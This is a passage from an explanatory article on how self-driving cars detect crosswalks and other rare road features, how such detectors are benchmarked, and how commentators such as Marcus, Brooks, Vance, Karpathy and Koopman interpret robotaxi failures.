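# How well self-driving cars see crosswalks and other rare road features, and what the gap between benchmarks and real roads shows

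## How a self-driving car finds a crosswalk, and how its detectors are scored

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, at least in the places and conditions its maker designed it for. To do this, it needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings. Engineers call the software that produces this description perception. Today it is mostly neural networks, trained on labelled examples to identify lanes, vehicles, people, signals and road markings from sensor readings. Researchers compare perception models on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores have risen a lot in a few years, but cars in service still mishandle some crosswalks, stopped school buses and work zones.

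A crosswalk, a marked place for pedestrians to cross, is useful for illustrating how such a system works. The painted markings change what the car has to do when a person is near them, so detecting them is one of several steps.

### From paint to braking

A self-driving car looks for crosswalks with several kinds of sensor. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes their different strengths and weaknesses. Cameras capture edges, colour and light, so they are good for identifying objects but poor for measuring distance. Lidar, a scanning laser, measures positions in three dimensions accurately, typically out to 50–150 m, but its points are sparse. Radar reaches 200–300 m and measures speed directly, but it produces even fewer points and locates them less precisely. The car relies mostly on its cameras to detect a crosswalk, because painted stripes have no height. Radar therefore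 adds almost nothing, and lidar can only detect the stripes by how strongly the paint reflects the laser.

A camera image shows the road in perspective, but the car plans its path on a top-down view, so the network converts image features into a top-down grid, a step called lifting. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) sorts lifting methods into two families. Some take each grid cell and look up the part of the image that should show that patch of ground. Others estimate the depth at each pixel and use it to place the pixel's features on the grid. Both have to make up for depth information that a single image lacks, and an error at this step puts a correctly recognised crosswalk in the wrong place.

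Meanwhile, other parts of the system detect and track the woman. A forecasting model then predicts where she will be over the next few seconds, and especially whether she will step out. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) notes that such forecasts are the main input to motion planning. They are often wrong. In the 2022 forecasting contest on the Argoverse 2 dataset, a model could make six guesses about a road user's path over the next six seconds. In 19% of cases, all six of the winning entry's guesses ended more than 2 m from the road user's actual position. The organisers had picked difficult cases, so this figure overstates the error in ordinary traffic, but it shows that locating a person is easier than predicting what they will do.

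The car then has to follow traffic law, which in most places requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk, though the wording varies by jurisdiction. Some developers write such rules into the software, while others train a model on human driving and expect it to learn them. Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the car brakes, creeps forward or continues.

If the car carries on and the woman has to jump back, the car may have failed to detect the crosswalk, as a bystander would probably conclude. It may also have detected the crosswalk but missed the woman, detected both but wrongly predicted that she would wait, or predicted correctly but braked too late. A crosswalk detection score measures only the first of these failures.

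### Stored maps and live maps

"Vision failure" may also be the wrong term because the car may not have been trying to detect the paint. Many systems carry an HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, edges, crosswalks and signals. The car works out its position on the map and looks up what should be ahead. Caesar and colleagues, for example, built a map of lidar points for the districts where they recorded, and located their cars in it to within 10 cm.

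A stored map can become outdated as streets change. Wilson and colleagues gave each recording in their dataset a separate local map partly because a crosswalk may change between visits. A car with an outdated map can miss a freshly painted crosswalk that is plainly visible in its camera images, unless another part of the system checks the map against them. Building and maintaining the maps also takes a great deal of human labour. To reduce this work, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *HDMapNet* that the car predict the local map from its own cameras and lidar as it drives, an approach called online mapping. This removes the need for a stored map that could become outdated, but the model has to handle streets that are new to it.

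In practice, systems combine the two approaches. *GlobalMapNet* (2024) merges the live maps from many drives into one stored map, then uses it to improve later predictions. *Mind the map!* (2023) starts from an existing map that contains errors and uses the sensors to correct it. It is therefore useful to know how much a given car relies on the stored crosswalk and how much on the one its sensors detect, but a detection benchmark cannot measure this.

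### What exactly the model has to output

The simplest form of the task is image classification, which means deciding whether a picture contains a crosswalk. For *Automatic Large-Scale Data Acquisition via Crowdsourcing for Crosswalk Classification* (2018), Berriel, Rossi and colleagues collected 657,691 Google Street View images from Brazil and labelled them automatically using OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. Their network reached 94.12% accuracy on regions held out of training, and 96.30% after a person had checked the labels of the crosswalk images in the training data.

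Those are high numbers for 2018, but accuracy can be misleadingly high when most images contain no crosswalk. Only 33,959 images in the whole collection were labelled as showing one, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 95% of the time. To avoid this problem, Berriel and colleagues tested on two images without a crosswalk for every image with one, which lowers the always-no program's score to 67%. Their result therefore reflects a real ability to recognise crosswalks, but it is of limited use to a car, which also needs to know where to stop.

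Object detection adds a location by drawing a box around each crosswalk. *CrosswalkNet* (Bhuyan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this on aerial photographs of Massachusetts, using boxes that can rotate because an upright box around a slanted crosswalk takes in a lot of bare road. The detector found 93.3% of the crosswalks in the validation images, and 96.5% of its detections were correct. Detecting crosswalks is easier from the air than from a car, because a crosswalk seen from straight above has the same size and shape wherever it is in the picture, and the software doesn't have to respond within a second or two. The detector was built for transport planners, and its scores don't measure how well a car would detect crosswalks.

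Segmentation labels every pixel, or every cell of a top-down grid, as crosswalk, lane marking, road edge and so on. It captures irregular shapes well but tends to merge adjacent crosswalks into one, as Bhuyan and colleagues found when they tried it.

In most current work on online mapping, a model outlines map elements in a top-down view. It returns a list of elements, each with a class, a confidence score and a sequence of points. The points form lines for lane dividers and road boundaries, and usually closed shapes for crosswalks. A planner can use this format most directly.

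### Why paint is hard to find

Berriel and colleagues examined their network's errors. Besides plain mistakes, the crosswalks it missed tended to be behind vehicles or people, painted in a less common style, such as stripes on a red or blue background, or faded. False alarms came from arrows and lettering on the road, crosswalks on side streets, and crosswalks that the human annotator had judged too far away to count.

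That last item is partly a measurement error. In one video sequence, Berriel and colleagues' models began to report a crosswalk up to 50 frames (less than two seconds) before the annotator marked it, and each of those frames counted as an error. They concede that deciding when an approaching crosswalk starts to count is subjective.

Crosswalks come in several styles. Bhuyan and colleagues grouped the broad-striped patterns (zebra, continental, ladder) into one class and pairs of parallel lines into another. They also labelled crosswalks of solid paving, which are sometimes raised, but dropped them because there were too few examples. A detector not trained on a style may well fail on it, and a benchmark that leaves out the style will not measure that failure.

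A car's camera also sees the crosswalk at a shallow angle, which makes it look thinner with distance. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and has the resolution and field of view of the front camera in nuScenes, a crosswalk 3 m deep fills about 40 of the image's 900 rows of pixels at 10 m, but only about five at 30 m. At that size, rain on the lens, glare from a wet road at night or a bus in the next lane can easily obscure it. In the Massachusetts aerial photographs, where a pixel covers 15 cm, the same crosswalk is always 20 pixels deep.

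Recent models make mostly the kinds of errors one would expect from this. *ReSMap* (2026) compares several online-mapping models at a single intersection. One added crosswalks that did not exist, and another broke the real ones into fragments. ReSMap's own model, which also receives a satellite image, recovered all three crosswalks. The model's developers chose this example, so it illustrates the kinds of error, not how often they occur.

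### Two datasets

Much of the research on online mapping uses two public datasets. One is nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy released in 2019. It contains 1,000 hand-picked 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The dataset also includes a human-drawn map of the area.

Argoverse 2, a later release by researchers then mostly at Argo AI, has 1,000 annotated sequences of about 15 seconds from six US cities. Each sequence includes camera images, lidar and a local HD map with the 3D shape of every crosswalk.

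Both datasets remain the standard. *MapLightning* (2026) still trains and tests on them, with the usual classes of road boundary, lane divider and crosswalk. In nuScenes, 11.6% of the labelled frames show night scenes and 19.4% show rain. Researchers often simulate harsher conditions. *SATMapTR* (2025), for example, adds artificial fog, snow and low light to nuScenes images and switches off individual cameras.

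### Counting hits and misses

Nearly every score is based on two ratios. The detection rate (known as recall in machine learning) is the share of real features that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right. If a street has ten crosswalks and a model detects eight, six of them real, its detection rate is 60% and its precision is 75%.

A model attaches a confidence to each detection, and its user sets the minimum confidence for a detection to count. Lowering that minimum lets the model find more crosswalks but also raises more false alarms. For a self-driving car, a missed crosswalk may endanger a pedestrian, and a false alarm may cause needless braking in front of the vehicle behind.

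All this assumes a way to decide whether a detection matches a real crosswalk. For boxes and pixels the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that prediction and truth share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a crosswalk is 3 m deep and 10 m wide and the model places it 1 m too far down the road, the two shapes share 20 m² and together cover 40 m², so the IoU is 0.5. Many box benchmarks would barely accept that match. But IoU penalizes small position errors heavily when the object is small. A predicted box for a pedestrian may be only slightly off and still not overlap the real box, which gives it a score of zero. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes in nuScenes by the distance between their centres.

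Outlines call for a different measure, the Chamfer distance. In its simplest form, take points along the predicted outline $P$, measure from each to the nearest point of the true outline $G$, and average:

$$CD = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in G}\lVert p-q\rVert$$

*Multimodal HD Mapping for Intersections by Intelligent Roadside Units* (2025) uses this one-way version but warns against relying on it alone, and combines it with IoU. A short piece of predicted outline that lies exactly on the real one has a distance of zero, however little of the crosswalk it covers. Measuring in both directions fixes this, because it also counts the distance from the uncovered part of the real outline to the nearest predicted point.

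Papers also define this distance differently. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) prints a two-way formula that squares each distance and adds the two directions. If a predicted line runs parallel to the true one, 0.8 m away, its distance is 0.8 by the one-way formula and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 by the squared two-way formula. With a limit of 1.0, the prediction passes under the one-way formula but fails under the two-way one. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same evaluation code, or at least the same formula.

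The usual limits for online mapping are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. *MGMap* (2024) uses these limits and adds a second score, which measures how much the outlines overlap when drawn as slightly thickened lines on a pixel grid. *DAMap* (2025) reports results under an easy and a hard set of limits.

### Average precision, worked by hand

Average precision (AP) combines detection rate and precision in one number, without anyone having to choose a confidence level. In an example with invented distances, the test area contains five real crosswalks and the model makes five predictions. Scoring starts with the most confident prediction and works down, using a distance limit of 1.0 m. Each of the top four predictions belongs to a different crosswalk.

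| Rank | Confidence | Distance from the real crosswalk | Correct at 1.0 m? | Precision so far | Detection rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 m | yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.7 m | yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.2 m | no | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.4 m | yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 5 | 0.40 | no crosswalk nearby | no | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |

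AP is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Each correct prediction raises the detection rate by one fifth, so the area is the sum of the precisions at the correct predictions, divided by five: (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.55, or 55 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The two crosswalks the model never found within 1.0 m add nothing to the sum.

Now change the limit. At 0.5 m only the predictions at ranks 1 and 4 count, with precisions of 1 and 2/4, and AP falls to 30. At 1.5 m the top four all count and AP is 80. The published figure would be the mean of the three, 55. (Evaluation programs differ in how they draw the curve. The one for boxes in nuScenes, for example, discards the part where precision or detection rate is below 10%.)

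The model found the crosswalk at rank 3 but placed it 1.2 m off. At the 1.0 m limit, this counts as both a false alarm and a miss. A middling AP can therefore mean that a model fails to detect crosswalks or that it draws them imprecisely, which are very different faults for a car that needs to slow down in time.

### Reading a published score

Papers usually lead with mAP, the mean of the AP values over the classes. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) lists 31 models. One of them, PivotNet, scores 53.8 on crosswalks, 58.8 on lane dividers and 59.6 on road boundaries, for an mAP of 57.4. HDMapNet, a pioneering model from 2021, scores 14.4 on crosswalks and has an mAP of 23.0. In early 2026, *PredMapNet* reported an mAP of 76.9 on the original nuScenes split, but scores on that split are inflated because some streets appear in both the training and test data.

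A model's mean score across road features (mAP) can improve while its crosswalk score gets worse, so crosswalk detection has to be judged by its own AP. On a version of nuScenes that keeps test streets out of the training data, *D2HDMap* (2026) scores 44.8 mAP, compared with 35.6 for the previous best model, but its crosswalk AP is 22.4, compared with 32.9. The gain comes entirely from lane dividers and road boundaries, because D2HDMap starts from a rough map of the lines along which cars drive, which contains little information about where people cross.

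A stored map also improves crosswalk AP, and how much depends on what is wrong with the map. *Mind the map!* reports a crosswalk AP of 78.4 when the existing map's elements are shifted, and 62.1 when noise disturbs every point.

The scored area is small. *Learning to Generate Vectorized Maps at Intersections with Multiple Roadside Cameras* (2025) gives the usual range for nuScenes as 15 m to each side of the car and 30 m ahead and behind. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 m in just over two seconds. *StreamMapNet* (2023) extends the range to 50 m ahead but also loosens the limits to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m, so its long-range scores cannot be compared directly with the short-range ones.

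AP also scores each frame separately, so a crosswalk that flickers in and out of the predicted map can get a fair score while giving the planner a poor basis for braking. In 2018, Berriel and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting whole crosswalks in video, crediting one only if the model got it right in more than half of its frames. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) rates 42 mapping models and variants on how steady the presence, position and shape of their predictions are, alongside mAP. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of an error, so missing a crosswalk on an empty street lowers the score as much as missing one with a child on it.

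### What "rare" means

A car in a city centre may pass dozens of crosswalks in an hour, but they are scarce in the data. In the Brazilian collection, about 5% of the images had a crosswalk label, even though the routes ran from one known crosswalk to the next. Most highway driving has no crosswalks, and elsewhere a crosswalk may occupy only a few rows of pixels until the car is very close.

In North America, school buses swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and traffic around them generally has to stop. A bus with its arm out is rare everywhere, and even on a school route the arm is out only a small part of the time. The bus itself is large and easy to detect. A model that labels it "bus" is scored as correct on a bounding-box benchmark, even though the label omits the extended arm that requires the car to stop.

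Work zones, animals on the road and overturned lorries are each uncommon too, but there are so many kinds of uncommon situation, known as the long tail, that together they make up a noticeable share of driving. In nuScenes, the most common class of object has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common.

These counts overstate how often rare things appear on the road, because unusual scenes were deliberately chosen for nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The labels also aren't independent examples, since the same object can be labelled in many frames. Wilson and colleagues made sure that 26 of their object categories had at least 6,000 labelled boxes each. But their annotators labelled ten frames per second, so an object that stays in view for a whole 15-second sequence yields 150 boxes, and 6,000 boxes could come from as few as 40 objects.

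## Three readings of the failures

People who agree about what a driverless car did wrong often disagree about what kind of mistake it was, and therefore about how to fix it. Suppose a driverless taxi passes a school bus whose stop arm is out. Some researchers think the car cannot reason about anything missing from its training data. Others think it usually drives well enough, but that driving requires near-perfect reliability. Safety engineers tend to ask why the car didn't slow down and get help when it could no longer make sense of the scene.

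### A limit of current AI

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, blames the failures on outliers, unusual circumstances that confuse machine learning. Developers train and test a model on similar data, he argues, so its test score carries over to the street only as far as the street resembles that data. More complicated domains produce more unanticipated outliers, and nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up on a road.

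He first made the case at length in a 2016 interview, using the example of a parade. A driver who has hardly ever met one can see a lot of people in the road and decide to stop and wait. A system that has mostly memorised examples may fail to match the crowd to anything it has stored. Google's engineers had considered it a triumph in late 2015 that their cars could recognise leaves, but he pointed out that many other uncommon things remained, each with little data. Driving styles posed the same problem, since a car trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might do badly in New York.

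In 2023, Marcus thought nearly every word still applied, though snow and rain had become less of a problem. California's Public Utilities Commission had just allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, to run robotaxis all over San Francisco at any hour. Within a week, one driverless car got stuck in concrete, and ten more stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. Marcus saw the concrete as another example of the endless supply of unfamiliar situations. By his count, the industry had already spent over $100 billion. He wants researchers to develop methods that depend less on what their data happens to include and more on reasoning, and he expects the same weakness to appear in medicine, household robots and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

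In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes what the reasoning involves, using examples from his own neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its one-way streets are so narrow that any stopped vehicle blocks everyone behind it, and the driver behind has to work out why it stopped. If the person in front is texting, a very gentle toot of the horn is fine. If they are helping a frail passenger out of the car, any toot is rude and distressing. A rubbish truck will stop again every few yards, so it is best to take the next side street, even if it leads in the wrong direction. A parcel van probably won't stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait.

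One morning he reached a junction where roadworks and a small orange "No Entry" sign blocked the only legal exit, so he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A perception model could label every truck and sign in these scenes correctly, and the car could still be unable to choose the right action.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used the difficulty of driving to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area, is far off. An AGI could certainly drive at least as well as a person, but a car doesn't need general intelligence to drive itself. Driving therefore sets a lower bound on the difficulty of AGI, and he thinks a very low one. For the timing he relied on Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. If driverless cars are that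 far off, AGI must be at least as far off.

Readers objected that cities could rebuild their roads to suit self-driving cars, or that AI had beaten the best human Go players sooner than experts expected. Brooks replied that these points missed the logic of his argument, which was that human-level intelligence includes the ability to drive on ordinary roads and so cannot arrive before that ability does. He also denied having said that cars fail because they lack general intelligence.

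He used "driving" to mean what engineers call Level 5, the ability to drive on any road in any conditions that a person could manage. A Level 4 car also needs no driver, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Urmson expected small Level 4 services within about five years, and Brooks saw no conflict between that forecast and his own argument.

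Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same point in 2023 when she asked how likely it was that Level 5 driving would still be unsolved that year if AGI was going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. Driving seemed to her a narrow skill that needs far less sophistication than general intelligence, so she expected AI to master it fairly early as it progressed from playing video games to doing almost everything. She asked readers why that intuition might be wrong.

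By 2025 she was more certain, and saw no plausible reason for driving to remain unsolved if AGI was imminent. Tesla's slow progress had done most to persuade her. She had once believed that enough data and training would produce a car that could drive anywhere. Tesla had years of data from a very large number of customers' cars, and she concluded that it still had not produced such a car. In October 2026 she was still criticising forecasts of powerful AI, to judge by the title of her latest post, "The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI".

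Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Any AI with human-level general intelligence could drive wherever and whenever a typical person can.
2. Driving demands much less than general intelligence, so AI should master it well before it reaches general intelligence.
3. After decades of work and enormous spending, no AI drives like this without human help.
4. The main obstacle is that these systems learn from examples, and roads keep producing situations that the examples don't cover.
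5. Other current AI, chatbots included, learns from examples in much the same way.

Conclusion: the failures on the road come from a limit of current AI in general, and AGI is probably not close.

Brooks and Bouchard supply the first two premises, Marcus supplies the last two, and all three assert the third. Someone who accepts only the first three premises can conclude, without any theory of why the cars fail, that AGI has not arrived and, given a forecast like Urmson's, that it is far off. Blaming the failures on a limit that cars share with other AI also requires the fourth and fifth premises.

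Brooks has since changed his view of how soon robotaxis could arrive. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service where riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like one, eight years ahead of that date. He adds that Waymo "has a shot" at succeeding.

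But he does not accept that the promised technology has arrived, because the cars can call on remote staff when they are stuck. The companies don't publish how often this happens, though he says people believe it is once every few miles. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true.

Brooks saw another example on his own street in November 2025. A driver was delivering a pallet to his house from a truck that faced uphill. As the driver moved the nine-foot load onto the lift gate at the back, it stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks had to walk straight at it three times to make it back away. Eventually the car turned and left uphill, and he infers that a remote worker had redirected it. He thinks any human driver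 would have understood that the truck would not reverse down the hill, and would have turned round. This is a single anecdote, but the car had no obvious trouble detecting the truck. By Brooks's account, it failed to see the man behind the truck and to interpret the situation.

### A shortfall in reliability

Some people who have built AI products think that self-driving cars mainly lack reliability, as distinct from generality, which is the ability to handle new tasks and situations unlike those in the training data. A system can have one without the other. For example, a pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake but does only one thing, while a chatbot will attempt nearly anything and makes mistakes at all of it.

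Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked why AI for text and images had advanced so quickly while self-driving cars seemed never to get past testing. Google had started its car project four years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, but 13 years into the project it had still not deployed the cars on a large scale. Her main explanation was that benchmarks measure models' average performance, while driving requires them to match people's worst-case performance.

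Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. On MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, the best models reach about three nines. The test set has only 10,000 images, so a three-nines model makes ten errors, and a handful of the images are ambiguous. MNIST can therefore hardly measure further gains in reliability, and researchers have little reason to pursue them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached about 99.997%, or roughly one failure in 33,000, when it worked specifically on worst-case behaviour in a text generator.

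Vance made a rough estimate for human drivers. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. (The post prints the percentage with one nine too many.) By this measure, people are about 300,000 times as reliable as Redwood's text generator, even though they drive on open roads, where strange cases aren't filtered out and machinery sometimes breaks. She concedes that the inputs are debatable, such as whether to count drunk drivers, but is confident that any reasonable method would put people many orders of magnitude ahead.

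The table uses her assumption of 100 decisions per mile. With *n* nines, a car goes an average of 10ⁿ/100 miles between failures. The last column applies this to the 200 million miles that Waymo had driven without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The failures in that column are hypothetical, not Waymo's record.

| Nines | Share of decisions right | One failure in | Miles between failures | Failures in 200 million miles |
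|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 0.1 | 2 billion |
| 2 | 99% | 100 | 1 | 200 million |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 million |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 100 | 2 million |
| 5 | 99.999% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 10 million | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 99.99999999% | 10 billion | 100 million | 2 |

The detector that found 93.3% of the crosswalks in aerial photographs of Massachusetts has one nine. A crosswalk detector doesn't need ten nines, because a missed crosswalk is much less serious than a fatal decision. Most crosswalks are empty at any given moment, and a car gets many looks at each. Still, a model can improve a lot on a benchmark and remain in the first two rows of the table.

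One reader objected that 99.9% on MNIST is practically perfect, because people have mislabelled some of the images or can't agree on what they show. Vance answered that 99.9% is as good as 100% for some tasks but far worse for others, such as operating heavy machinery. The field has designed most of its models, datasets and scores for the first kind of task.

Vance's other estimates suggest that driving is not a special case. Cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about one in 300,000. If an operation offers the surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, an AI surgeon would need to be 99.999998% reliable at each one to match that rate. She had also worked on AI for McDonald's drive-through restaurants, where a single offensive remark to a customer can make the news. The project gave up generality for reliability by not letting the language model generate any text. People approved every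 line in advance, and engineers built the lines in by hand. Vance is sure that future AI will match human drivers, but she expects each additional nine of reliability to take about the same amount of engineering effort.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, reached the same view. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long, and Karpathy answered that it was nowhere near finished. Carnegie Mellon University had demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986, and around 2014 an early Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, which made him think the product was close. He now puts little trust in demonstrations. He describes the work that remains after a demo succeeds 90% of the time as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work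 as the one before.

This explains why progress can look as if it has stopped. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures from every hundred attempts, which a passenger would notice within days. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% may take engineers just as long, but it removes only nine failures from every hundred thousand attempts, which the passenger will probably never notice. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, another five would take about 8 to 12.5 years. This estimate is rough because he wasn't sure of the count. He also didn't say what his nines measured, so they can't be compared with Vance's fatal decisions.

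According to Karpathy, the gap between demo and product is wide wherever failures have serious consequences, as in driving or software that protects millions of people's personal data. In the many jobs that tolerate mistakes, a good demo may be close to a good product. Much of the remaining work on AI in high-stakes fields is therefore to patiently fix one type of failure after another.

He also pointed out that people still help the driverless cars remotely, so the companies have partly moved the human out of sight. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the same interview, he thinks AGI is at least a decade away and that many companies exaggerate what their AI agents can do. He said his years working on cars had shaped his timelines.

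### A tail that never ends

Another reader of Vance's post suggested that people are good at being careful, though not especially good at classifying what they see. When a driver sees something ahead that makes no sense, they slow down just in case.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes such a case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with room to drive between them. He had no training for that scene, but it seemed odd, so he slowed down to give himself time to think. The dog was standing on its hind legs, and he realized it was straining against a leash too thin for him to see. If he had kept going, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road.

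He defines an edge case more broadly than usual, as anything under-represented in a system's training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Someone in a heavy parka is an edge case for a car trained only in summer. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or around construction sites. He holds that, broken equipment aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, so a company that excuses an incident by calling it one has explained very little.

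More data helps with some of these cases. If the training data contains dry roads and wet roads, engineers can add damp ones, which lie in between, or frozen ones, which lie far outside. Events that belong to ordinary driving but are too rare to appear in any realistic sample are harder to deal with. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more and would conclude that such prizes don't exist. The odds of the jackpot are 1 in 292,201,338. Buying three tickets for every mile driven would make a jackpot about as likely as dying in a crash, which agrees with Vance's figure of one death per 100 million miles.

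Such events belong to the long tail, and fixing them one kind at a time makes little difference, a pattern Koopman calls a heavy tail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It will meet some surprise every 1,000 miles. If engineers find and fix 100 of the kinds, the interval rises only to about 1,010 miles.

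Many of the surprises involve only familiar objects. The training data will contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they fit together. For example, a pedestrian may have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Similarly, a crossing guard's stop paddle applies only when raised, and a stop sign printed on a pupil's T-shirt can be ignored, provided that the car recognises the pupil as a pedestrian.

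Koopman doubts that training on each problem as it appears will be enough, because the supply of combinations is practically endless and retraining doesn't always work. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single training process covers everything from sensor readings to driving decisions. This approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering, but he thinks engineers may struggle to find the data that will remove an unwanted behaviour once the system has learned it.

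Catching every edge case was never the goal, in his view. The industry has to catch enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, and he thinks that point is easily a decade away, if anyone reaches it at all. He made a similar argument as early as 2018, in a paper called *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. Until then safety depends on what happens when the car meets something it doesn't understand. Companies rely on remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer the car's questions or suggest what it should do. Koopman considers these workers essential to safety and objects when companies describe their help as optional advice. He regards a robotaxi as a joint driver, part computer and part human, and the pair has to get four things right:

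- The car has to know when to ask. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in just the situations it has not trained for, so this is a hard technical problem.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A person lying on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control. Taking in a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
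- The assistant has to be right. If a car asks whether a light is red and the person gets it wrong, the car can't be expected to discover the error before it accelerates into the junction.

Koopman says that in a very real sense every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four.

The power cut that hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which Brooks describes in his scorecard, illustrates the third reading. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars recognised when they needed help, but their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively. That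 should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also leaves more to the car's judgement. Brooks thinks the confirmation requests were a debugging feature that Waymo left in place until it had too many cars for the feature to work.

Koopman expects more such trouble as fleets grow, because more cars in more cities will encounter more edge cases. He wants companies to plan for surges in demand, including those caused by earthquakes and hurricanes. He also wants them to fix a problem when an edge case first appears instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story, and points out that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for planes to crash.

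### Where the readings part

Defenders of all three readings accept that unusual situations cause much of the trouble, and none believes that robotaxis now drive everywhere without human help. They disagree on four points.

Marcus and Vance disagree about whether a benchmark score measures how well a model sees. If Marcus is right that the systems mostly match new scenes to memorised ones, crosswalk scores should fall sharply on streets the model has never encountered. On Vance's account, a good score is evidence of average ability, so a model could keep most of its score in a new city and still be far too unreliable to drive there.

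They also disagree about whether more data can solve the problem of rare events. Marcus wants different methods. Karpathy describes a long process in which enough work can achieve each additional nine of reliability, while Koopman doubts that anyone can collect enough data on rare events to do without people. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in August 2026 that deploying self-driving cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has long experience with the problem, but it also has a large lead to protect, and a shortcut would help its rivals most.

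Conclusions from the road record depend partly on what one counts. Vance's comparison requires deaths per mile. Brooks watches how often people have to intervene, because he expects that rate to decide whether the business makes money. Koopman argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so he would include dangerous mistakes that happened to hurt nobody.

The readings differ most on whether driving bears on general AI at all. Brooks and Bouchard think it does, because a system that can't yet drive can't be close to general AI, which is harder. But if reliability and generality are separate qualities, an AI could be very general and still be unfit to drive, and the cars' failures would be weak evidence of when such an AI will arrive. Karpathy's view is somewhere in between. He thinks the cars have too few nines of reliability, but he still takes their slow progress as a guide to how long AI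 will need in other work where mistakes are serious. Koopman's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a car that meets something it has never seen needs a safe way to respond whether or not general AI is near.

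## Whether crosswalk scores hold up in unseen places

If Marcus's account is right, crosswalk scores should collapse on unfamiliar streets, which is not necessarily so under Vance's. For years, researchers could not test this with the two standard datasets because many of the test streets also appear in the training data.

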